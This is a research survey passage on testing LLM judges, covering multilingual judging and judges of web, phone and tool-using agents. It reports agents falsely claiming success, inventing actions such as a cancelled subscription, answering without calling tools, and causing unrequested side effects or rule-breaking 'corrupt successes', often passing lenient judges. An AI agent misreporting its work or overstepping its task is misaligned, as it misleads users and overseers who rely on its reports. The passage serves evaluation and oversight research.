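Few studies check a judge in every language they use it for. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers up to November 2025 and found 650 that mentioned LLM judges. Only 33 of these used a judge to evaluate text in a multilingual setting or in a low-resource language (one with little data for training LLMs). The search covered only titles and abstracts in one archive, so it missed some work.

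Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, but by the survey's classification only 15 did so in every language the judge worked in. One team built a judge of dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct without checking any of them.

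GPT models served as judges in 26 of the papers, and ten of those used no other model family. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

Where researchers did check, agreement between LLM judges and people depended on both the language and the format. In one study of ten Indian languages, Fleiss' kappa between GPT-4 and people was 0.49 when they compared two answers and 0.31 when they scored single answers. Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Pairwise judging may therefore be safer in a language where nobody has tested the judge's scores, if the task allows it.

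Doğruöz and colleagues end with a checklist for authors and reviewers. These are the questions most useful to someone who wants to rely on a judge:

- Which languages will the judge work in, and how much data exists for each?
- Has anyone compared its verdicts with people's in each of those languages?
- Does each language have its own result with a confidence interval?
- Who were the human annotators, and how well did they know the language and the subject?
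- Did the study allow for disagreement among them, and for cultural differences between people who share a language?
- Did it test more than one judge?
- Would a simpler measure work as well, or catch errors that the judge misses?

A measure that counts matching characters can show that an answer is in the wrong variety of a language.

### Professional work and agents

At least three of the 33 papers concern medicine or law. One tested how well LLM judges assess Romanian doctors' communication in online consultations, using 100 exchanges that experts had labelled. General judges did poorly until the researchers adapted them to the task. Another had DeepSeek-V3 score summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with lawyers' scores. The correlation was somewhat higher for checkable details, such as the articles of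 law cited, and 0.07 for subjective qualities such as clarity. A third paper used GPT and Gemini models to judge translations of Swiss legal texts. Their scores matched human scores better than five other automatic measures did, but the paper did not say which languages its overall figure covered.

The studies of German and Polish medical answers, German law exams and Chinese writing preferences extend this evidence, but each covers only one or two languages and one kind of work. None tested a judge on the same professional answers in several languages, so they can't show how much of a judge's error comes from the language and how much from the subject.

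None of the 33 papers tests a judge of agents. KC's software can damage the record of an agent's work in nine ways, such as by inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but the paper reports no results for these tests in any language. A judge of agents may have to read a request in Hindi, a web page in English and an error message from a program, and a test in only one language wouldn't show whether it can follow all three.

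A team can test whether a judge's errors come from the language or the subject matter. Suppose a clinic wants to check replies to patients in Swahili. Swahili-speaking clinicians label a sample of real replies, a translator puts the questions and replies into English, and the judge grades both versions. If its grades match the clinicians' labels in English but not in Swahili, the clinic could translate replies before judging them, as long as someone checks that the translation doesn't repair a confusing sentence or soften a warning. If they match in neither language, the clinic needs a judge that is more accurate on medical questions.

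## Testing judges of whether an agent completed its task

An agent is an LLM that acts on a computer, for example by clicking through a shop's website to place an order. Its judge has to decide whether the right order went through. The agent's final message may be wrong about this, so the judge works from the trajectory, the record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions.

Each step in a web agent's trajectory contains a screenshot, the action (such as a click or some typed text), the agent's stated reason for it, and the structure of the page. This structure is often an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields. The tree includes details that a screenshot misses, but it may not show where an item appears or what it looks like. Phone agents produce similar records. A long run doesn't fit in one prompt, so many judges get all the actions and reasons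 but only the last screen.

### The agent's own account

Agents sometimes misdescribe their own work, and judges accept these descriptions. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

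A judge that reads only the request and the final reply can't catch such errors, although its score may suggest otherwise. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested this by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, a judge of this type flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. But it saw the same text for the clean runs, so it flagged them just as often. Its detection rate was therefore zero after subtracting the rate of false alarms on clean runs.

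Even judges that see screenshots rely heavily on the text of the agent's actions and reasoning. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 web, phone and desktop runs that people had labelled. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 made little difference. The judges' most common mistake was to accept an incomplete task, and they wrongly accepted runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected them.

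When the team removed the agent's reasoning but kept its actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A developer could therefore withhold the reasoning from the judge with little loss of accuracy, but would need to test whether this reduces false passes.

### AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench from 1,302 trajectories of agents, based on four LLMs, attempting 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. The tasks included shopping, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. Two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time, but the team measured agreement only for one agent on one of the five benchmarks.

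The team tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs. They focused on precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, because developers often train new agents on the runs a judge accepts. GPT-4o reading the final accessibility tree had the highest precision, 69.8%, and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs.

A judge's precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed. The published figures imply that 295 of the 1,106 runs succeeded. GPT-4o accepted 245 of these and 106 of the 811 failures, a false-pass rate of 13%. If half the runs had succeeded, the same judge's precision would have been about 86% instead of 70%. Comparing precision across two benchmarks therefore requires knowing how often the agents succeeded in each.

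Newer judges have exceeded 70% precision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same runs, without screenshots. The ordinary LLM judges had a precision of 77% to 89%, but they found only 35% to 65% of the successful runs.

Some of those missed successes may be failures. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, rechecked 30 AgentRewardBench runs labeled as successes and considered eight to be failures. They used different guidelines, so the original annotators didn't necessarily make mistakes, but the benchmark would count a strict judge as wrong for rejecting those eight runs.

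Rosset and colleagues also built a judge, the Universal Verifier, that checks the agent's claims against screenshots:

1. It writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the criteria, and trusts the screenshots where they contradict the agent.
4. It looks separately for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
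5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier's false-pass rate was 1% on the 140 runs that the team used during development and 8% on 106 runs with labels from outside annotators. Two older judges had rates of 22% to 60% on the same runs. The 8% is the better estimate for new work, though it may be too low because the outside annotators saw the verifier's criteria before they labelled the runs. The verifier also missed almost a third of the successes in both sets. Some of the verifier's advantage comes from its newer model, GPT-5.2. When the team used that model in the older judges, their false-pass rates fell to between 7% and 28%.

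### Rule-based checks

Most web benchmarks compute their official scores with a program written for each task, not an LLM judge. The program might look for a phrase in the agent's answer or a new record in a database. In AgentRewardBench, these rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any of the 12 judges, but they found only 55.9% of the successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named it.

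Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that such programs had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the agent had in fact succeeded, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The audit's 10.7% error rate is compatible with the finding that the rules missed 44% of successes in AgentRewardBench. Most runs fail, so the 130 successes that the rules missed make up only 14% of the runs they rejected. The audit took 93 of its 150 runs from AgentRewardBench, so it is only partly independent evidence. It couldn't measure false passes because it included no runs that the programs had accepted.

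Rules work best when a task leaves a definite record. On WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, rules accepted no failed runs and recognized 92% of the successful ones. Dong and colleagues found no wrongly rejected successes among 24 WorkArena runs, compared with five among 23 from WebArena, where many tasks require an answer in words. A developer with both kinds of task could use rules for those that leave a definite record and a judge for those that require an answer in words.

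Errors in either method can change which agent looks better. The table shows success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | Rule-based checks | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Lù and colleagues point out that the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts. The LLM judge made the same mistake, overstating Qwen's success rate by 19 points and the other agents' rates by 5 to 9.

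### Side effects

An agent can complete its task and still do harm, for instance by buying the right laptop but adding a warranty nobody wanted. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, calls this "harmful success" and warns that users reassured by the completed task may not notice deleted files or corrupted data. A judge that checks only whether the task was completed would pass such a run.

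The judges in AgentRewardBench were very poor at detecting side effects. Their recall figures imply that 72 of the 1,106 runs (6.5%) had side effects, so a judge that flagged every run would be right 6.5% of the time. The table compares this baseline with three of the judges, using flag rates calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Runs flagged | Side effects caught | Warnings that were right |
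|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every run | 100% | 100% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, accessibility tree | 64% | 71% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 77% | 92% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 21% | 44% | 14.1% |

GPT-4o mini's warnings about side effects were hardly better than chance. GPT-4o caught nearly all side effects, but only because it flagged most runs. Claude had the highest precision of any judge, but six in seven of its warnings were wrong.

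Some of the false alarms may be defensible, because the labels may be unreliable. Annotators had to say whether unnecessary actions "could lead to unintended side effects", which might cover anything from opening an irrelevant page to placing an order. Lù and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed on this question.

Rarity makes the problem worse, and would do so even for a good judge. If p is the share of runs with a side effect, r the judge's recall and f the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags, then:

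precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a judge catches 90% of side effects and wrongly flags 10% of clean runs.

| Runs with a side effect | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 6.5% | 38% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

A test set made up mostly of violations can make a judge look far more useful than it will be where violations are rare. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested a judge of whether agents stay within the limits set for them, using 100 runs, of which 74 broke the limits. The judge wrongly flagged nine of the other 26, yet at least 86% of the runs it flagged were violations. If only 6.5% of runs broke the limits, the same false alarm rate would reduce its precision to 17% at best. Eight of the nine wrongly flagged runs had also been flagged by one or two of the five annotators, so most of the false alarms were on borderline cases.

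These numbers matter most when an agent can spend money or delete data. If a company's agent places 10,000 orders and 100 of them include something the customer didn't ask for, the judge in the table would flag 1,080 orders. Staff would have to check all of them to find 90 bad ones, and the other 10 bad orders would go through. Even a correct warning may come too late, because the judge reads the record after the agent has finished. For payments and deletions, it is safer to require a person's approval beforehand or to have a judge check each tool call before it runs.

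### MobileJudgeBench

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of phone agents, as AgentRewardBench had done for web agents. Its benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, with 88.4% agreement between pairs. 53% of the runs succeeded.

The team made 30 judges by combining six judging methods with five models. They adapted five of the methods from existing benchmarks and designed the sixth to be as simple as possible. The token counts are averages per run with GPT-5-mini as the model.

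| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy across five models | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its structure | 76.4–83.8% | 2,600 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of sub-goals | 78.1–83.7% | 18,800 |
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen contents as text | 79.0–88.2% | 8,500 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 80.1–90.6% | 21,900 |
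| AgentRewardBench | Last screen and a summary of the steps | 82.8–89.3% | 3,700 |
| Simple judge | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 84.9–90.9% | 3,500 |

The simple judge reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash, the highest of all 30. Its lead over SPA-Bench with the same model is within the margin of error. But in 25 same-model comparisons with the other methods, the simple judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used about a sixth as many tokens as SPA-Bench.

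Showing the simple judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. Sun and colleagues found almost no benefit from extra screenshots, probably because their judges also received the agent's reasoning at every step. The simple judge didn't have that text, so the images gave it more new information. Since the reasoning can mislead a judge, providing screenshots without it is a sensible starting point.

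The best phone judge, which had 90.9% accuracy, accepted about 15% of the failed runs, similar to the 13% that GPT-4o accepted on the web in AgentRewardBench. The phone judge's precision was higher (88% versus 69.8%) mainly because the phone agents succeeded about twice as often as the web agents.

Wang and colleagues then looked at runs that at least four of the five adapted methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, the judges wrongly rejected 30 of the 48 such runs and wrongly accepted 18. With Qwen2.5-VL, they wrongly accepted 71 of 78. GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely too much on the last screen. In one run, the agent created a folder as instructed and then moved to another screen, so the judges marked the run as a failure. Qwen often overlooked a condition or accepted half-finished work. It passed an agent that found a parking lot, although the user wanted the nearest one, and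 another that wrote a note without saving it.

Strictness also depended on the method. In the simple judge, GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected about 24 runs and wrongly accepted about 62.

### Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

Wang and colleagues tested which scores predict how well a judge ranks agents. They calculated 24 success rates, for four agents on up to six benchmarks each, and measured how closely each judge's ranking of the 24 matched the human ranking. Across the 30 judges, the closeness of this match had a correlation of 0.90 with F1, 0.89 with accuracy and 0.00 with precision.

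Precision predicts little about how well a judge ranks agents, because a judge can be consistently lenient and still put them in the right order. SPA-Bench with Qwen accepted so many failures that the success rates it gave agents were off by 17 points on average, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human one. AndroidArena with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 91% but missed a third of the successes, and its ranking correlation was only 0.69.

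The ranking test was fairly easy because human-labelled success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, and the 24 entries differed in benchmark difficulty as well as in agent. The team also measured the judges' accuracy and ranking quality on the same runs, which probably strengthens the link between the two.

To test the judges as sources of reward, the team trained a small phone agent with reinforcement learning four times. Three runs each used a different version of the simple judge, and the fourth used the rule-based checker that comes with AndroidWorld, the benchmark used for training. The last three columns show how often the trained agents succeeded.

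| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

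Training with more accurate judges produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 was more precise, and the agent trained with it did slightly better at its best checkpoint. Precision may matter because a false pass rewards the agent for failing. But the two agents tied at the final checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive.

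The rule-based checker had an unfair advantage because it also scored the final test, so its agent was trained and tested on the same criteria. The reported computing time implies only one training run for each source of reward, and the three seeds vary only the test. Repeating the training could change the order of the judges, especially the lower two.

Precision thus seems to matter more for training than for ranking. A developer can raise it by combining methods. With GPT-5-mini, accepting a run when at least three of the six methods passed it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

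### Long tasks, irreversible actions and expert work

Most of the tasks in these two benchmarks are short. Only 1.3% of the runs in MobileJudgeBench had more than 48 screenshots. By contrast, tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer desktop benchmark that Dong and colleagues cite, take a person about 1.6 hours.

Sun and colleagues collected agent runs of up to 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of their 27 judges, at 89.7%, but it scored only 69.7% on 284 hard cases. The agent had failed in about 70% of those cases, so a judge that rejected every run would have done about as well. A drop was to be expected because the team chose the hard cases mainly from runs the annotators had disagreed on. But in many of them the agent reported success and the record looked complete, and these are the cases that matter most in practice. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven judges on long computer tasks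 and also found that they struggled with subtle failures in runs that looked complete. Giving the judges tools didn't consistently help.

Neither AgentRewardBench nor MobileJudgeBench shows how judges handle actions with lasting consequences. The phone runs took place on emulators and affected no real services, and many of the web tasks used copies of websites. MobileJudgeBench tests only judges' verdicts on whether the task succeeded. AgentRewardBench also has side-effect labels, but they don't distinguish a wasted click from an unwanted payment, and 72 examples would be too few to measure recall for each kind of harm.

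Expert work is also missing from these tests. The annotators knew web agents or Android phones well and could tell whether an agent had updated a record. Their job wasn't to decide whether the agent had booked an expense to the right account or entered a safe dose, so a judge that matches their labels may miss mistakes of either kind.

The way these judges are currently validated is a poor model for validating judges of expert work. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents that adapt to their users, had two annotators each check 50 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 97%. This agreement is high, but only one person checked each run, so it can't be compared with how often two people agree.

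## Testing judges of an agent's steps and tool use

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. For example, a customer-service agent might issue a refund without checking whether the customer is entitled to one. If the customer is entitled, the database and the reply are both correct, but the agent broke a rule, and the next unchecked refund may be a mistake. An agent may also work in an unsafe order, such as deleting old files before confirming that the backup worked, or report a temperature it never looked up.

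*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a task completed through such violations a "corrupt success". Most agent benchmarks can't detect one because they check only what the agent achieved, not how. To assess how the agent completed a task, a judge needs a record of the agent's steps and information about which ones were required.

### AgentJudgeBench

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on sequences of tool calls. Its 3,808 synthetic workflows cover 15 areas of business, such as contract management. Each workflow offers 8 to 19 tools and has a known correct sequence of two to five calls. Every request comes in an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the harder versions are vaguer but have the same correct sequence. Five models wrote the calls, which were never run, so the benchmark tests how well judges assess plans rather than finished work.

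A program gives each plan four scores from 0 to 1:

- Right tools: 1 minus the number of missing or unneeded tools, divided by the number of expected tools, with a minimum of 0.
- Right parameters: the average over all calls. A call gets 1 if it has exactly the expected parameter names, 0.5 if it adds others, and 0 if it lacks one or uses an unexpected tool.
- Right order: the number of positions that contain the expected tool, divided by the expected number of calls.
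- Full coverage: the share of expected tools that the plan calls.

The judge rates each of the same four qualities 0, 0.5 or 1. Its alignment is 1 minus the average difference between its ratings and the program's scores. The parameter score covers only parameter names, so a refund of $1,000 instead of $10 would get full marks. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a judge would notice a wrong amount.

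Six judges rated every plan with and without the correct sequence in the prompt. The averages below cover the five models that wrote the plans and are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Easy, with sequence | Easy, without | Hard, with sequence | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.3% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 90.4% | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5% | 89.6% | 80.9% | 77.9% |
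| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 91.0% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 90.7% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 90.7% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

Verma and colleagues report that without the correct sequence, all the judges fall to between 77% and 82% on hard queries. They describe this as a ceiling that a more capable judge can't exceed.

Some judges did worse when they saw the correct sequence. By the team's averages, alignment fell by 3.9 points for Gemini and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues think these judges rely too much on the reference and penalise equally good alternatives. To test this, they gave Gemini the correct sequence for a different task. On medium and hard queries, its alignment was the same as with the right sequence. They see this as confirmation, but a judge that relied on the wrong sequence should have marked almost everything wrong and scored far lower. The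 prompt that includes a reference may simply make Gemini stricter.

Changing the judge's instructions had mixed effects. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, a rubric with a separate score for each quality raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With another judge and another model's plans, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy queries but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Turning written reasoning on or off in QwQ-32B changed alignment by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons.

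### What 80% alignment means

Suppose an agent should look up an order, check that it qualifies for a refund and then issue the refund. The agent's plan has the correct parameters but issues the refund before the check. A judge misses the error and gives the plan full marks.

| Quality | Program | Judge | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tools | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right parameters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right order | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
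| Full coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 83.3% |

The judge missed the only fault in the plan and still got 83.3%, which is above the 77–82% band. If the agent had left out the check, the judge would have got 66.7% for giving the plan full marks. A judge that noticed the wrong order could get at most 95.8%, because it can't give a score of one third.

The program can also be too strict about order. If B and C were independent lookups, their order wouldn't matter, but the program would still deduct the same points for A, C, B.

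If a judge gives every plan full marks, its match on each quality equals the program's score, so its alignment equals the plans' average score. Verma and colleagues expect 50% from a judge whose ratings are unrelated to the plans, but when most plans are largely correct, giving them all full marks is a much harder baseline to beat.

Several results suggest that the judges were close to this baseline. When Verma and colleagues withheld the correct sequence, they instructed the judges to start from full marks. The judges then agreed with one another on 92.6% of ratings, compared with 79.1% when they saw the sequence, an increase the researchers attribute to the prompt. The judges' averages also converged on easy queries, where they were within two points of one another. Scores depended far more on which model wrote the plans than on which judge rated them. On hard queries, average alignment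 ranged from 70.6% for plans by SmolLM3, the smallest model, to 84.3% for plans by Llama 3.3 70B.

When the team told judges to start from 0.5 instead, alignment rose by 5.6 points on SmolLM3's plans but by no more than 1 point on those of the three strongest models. They conclude that task difficulty sets the ceiling for capable models. That may be right, but alignment alone isn't enough evidence for it. The band doesn't mean that judges are right about four times in five. Someone choosing a judge needs to know its recall on faulty plans for each type of fault, because a judge that always gives full marks would have a recall of zero.

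The human check of the program's scores was also small, with one annotator reviewing 120 hard plans. The annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of all scores but only 82.5% of parameter scores, mostly because the annotator accepted harmless additions. QwQ-32B was the best judge by the program's scores but came fourth by the annotator's, which ranked GPT-OSS-120B first.

### What the judge sees and what it checks

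Judges can be tested more directly on runs where the location of the fault is known. The simulated support desk described in the previous section showed that a judge that sees only the agent's reply can't detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. In *trajectory-judge*, the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 runs with such faults, including refunds issued without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount, and none of the 100 clean runs.

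The instructions accounted for some of the difference. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 points to 69. It still caught every improper refund but missed most of the runs where the agent used the wrong tool.

Showing the judge the agent's steps didn't make it check the reply against them. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four invented sentences to its reply. The judge caught one of these sentences, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. One reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps and approved that run with 92% confidence. A developer should therefore test the judge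 on the reply separately, perhaps with a separate prompt that has the judge identify the recorded result supporting each claim.

A simple program with eight rules also did well on the steps. It caught every fault of four of the six kinds, including all the skipped eligibility checks, and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. It missed the other two kinds, invented sentences and wrong tools. A later rule that required the tools in a fixed sequence caught all 50 wrong tools, but when a real model ran the desk, it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. Strict rules about order work better for steps that must come first, such as an eligibility check before a payment, than for whole workflows.

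The judge that checked each step did worse on a real agent's mistakes than on inserted ones. The program labelled 13 of 60 runs by a real model as faulty, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. A judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program passed, while the judge that checked each step flagged 4. The sample is small and the program's labels miss two kinds of fault, but the result is a good reason to include an agent's own mistakes in any validation set.

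### The same runs under three checkers

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored the same agent runs in three ways. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The benchmark's stored "reference answers" only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" without the temperature. The first method looked for words from the reference in the agent's answer. The second took a majority vote of three LLM judges that compared the answer with the reference. The third, a program called the structured validator, checked which tools ran, with what parameters, what they changed, and whether the values in the answer came from the right tool results.

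Gurram also replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared each altered run with a normal run of the same task by the same model. The last column shows how much the replacement raised the error rate across 1,085 pairs.

| Checker | Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on 306 runs | Effect of one wrong argument on the error rate, seven models |
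|---|---|---|
| Word match | 63.4% | −3.2 points |
| Three LLM judges | 29.4% | +2.5 points |
| Structured validator | 5.6% | +22.0 points |

Gemini called no tool in 94% of those runs. Its answers mentioned the right city or event, so the word match often accepted them. A wrong argument made little difference to the LLM judges' verdicts, mainly because they had already marked most of the normal runs as wrong.

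The limited evidence explains this failure more than any general weakness of LLM judges. The three judges saw only a description of the task, and no judge can tell from that whether 31 degrees is the temperature the tool returned. People did no better with the same material. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88), but their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 runs. When Gurram checked these 18 against the tools' output, the validator was right on 16, the annotators were right on none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

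The tool-call sequences stored as correct answers also need checking. Gurram found that 360 of the 945 tasks the validator could check came with a sequence that contradicted the request, for example by naming a different product. Using those sequences as the reference would have lowered the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

Agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The software that ran the agents caused much of this. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and ended the run before making the call. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's built-in format for tool calls. The rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model. A developer can catch the problem without an LLM by checking the log for a successful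 tool call before a judge reads the answer.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. A log may show that an agent saved a spreadsheet but not what is in it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an agent as the judge, so that it can inspect the other agent's work before deciding.

One study tested an agent judge on 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving images at a given resolution. Three coding agents attempted each task, and three experts then checked every requirement. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so the three debated until they reached a consensus. The agent judge agreed with this consensus about 90% of the time, and an ordinary LLM judge agreed about 70% of the time.

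The 70% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the coding agents failed most requirements. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts about 63% of the time on average, or 79% if a requirement counts as met only when the requirements it depends on are also met. The agent judge beats both figures, but the test was small and covered only one kind of work.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark, with 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. The tasks include searching the web for information, organising files, changing database records, and editing presentations, documents and spreadsheets. For all tasks except web searches, the team replays the agent's actions to recreate the final state of the computer, and the judge can then open files, query the database or take screenshots. For web searches, the judge can look up the agent's claims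 online. The table compares F1 for two models with and without these tools.

| Task | Runs | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
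| Presentations | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Documents | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised F1 by about 13 points on average and helped both models on every kind of task. The gain was largest for presentations, probably because a list of clicks shows little of how a slide looks. Shi, Wang and colleagues say that their judges with tools outperform the best models without them, but this is true only of DeepSeek, since Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, ahead of GPT-5 mini with them.

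An F1 of 77 still leaves many errors. It could mean that the judge misses 23% of successful runs and that 23% of the runs it accepts are failures. If half the runs succeeded, a judge that accepted every run would score 67. The team aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures on the file and database tasks, so GPT-5 mini with tools was probably no better than such a judge on database work. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4 to 76.0 at medium effort but fell to 73.8 at high effort. Letting the judge take more turns did help, especially when the limit had been low.

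Six LLMs labeled the 27 broad-search runs by majority vote, so judges' scores on those runs partly measure agreement between models. People or human-checked programs labeled the rest.

Tools can also make a judge worse. On the harder items in *AgentHorizon*, where the judge reviews long recordings of computer work, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. With tools, Qwen rejected a quarter of the valid runs, compared with 6% when it received the whole recording at once. The recordings already contained the evidence, and Qwen seems to have found it more reliably when it didn't have to choose what to open. Similarly, You and colleagues found no uniform advantage for agentic judges on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose items are mostly self-contained.

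### Costs and new faults

An agent judge costs less than human experts but more than a single prompt. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, experts spent an estimated 86.5 hours on 165 runs, while the agent judge took about two hours and cost 2.4% as much. But Shi, Wang and colleagues limited their main test of tools to two models because of their budget, and each office task needed its own cloud computer. You and colleagues add that delays accumulate when each check depends on the last, which makes such judges hard to use for live moderation or training.

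Each extra action a judge takes is another chance to make a mistake. You et al. warn that a judge may check the wrong claim, misread a tool's output, or store a mistake in memory and repeat it in later cases. The verdict may still look well supported because it comes with a long record of checks.

Judges that write their own checking code can also be unreliable. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants write evaluations for 20 agents. Only 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt, rising to 65% when the assistant had detailed instructions and templates. Some of the failed evaluations ran without an error message but used made-up data or treated the agent's own output as the correct answer.

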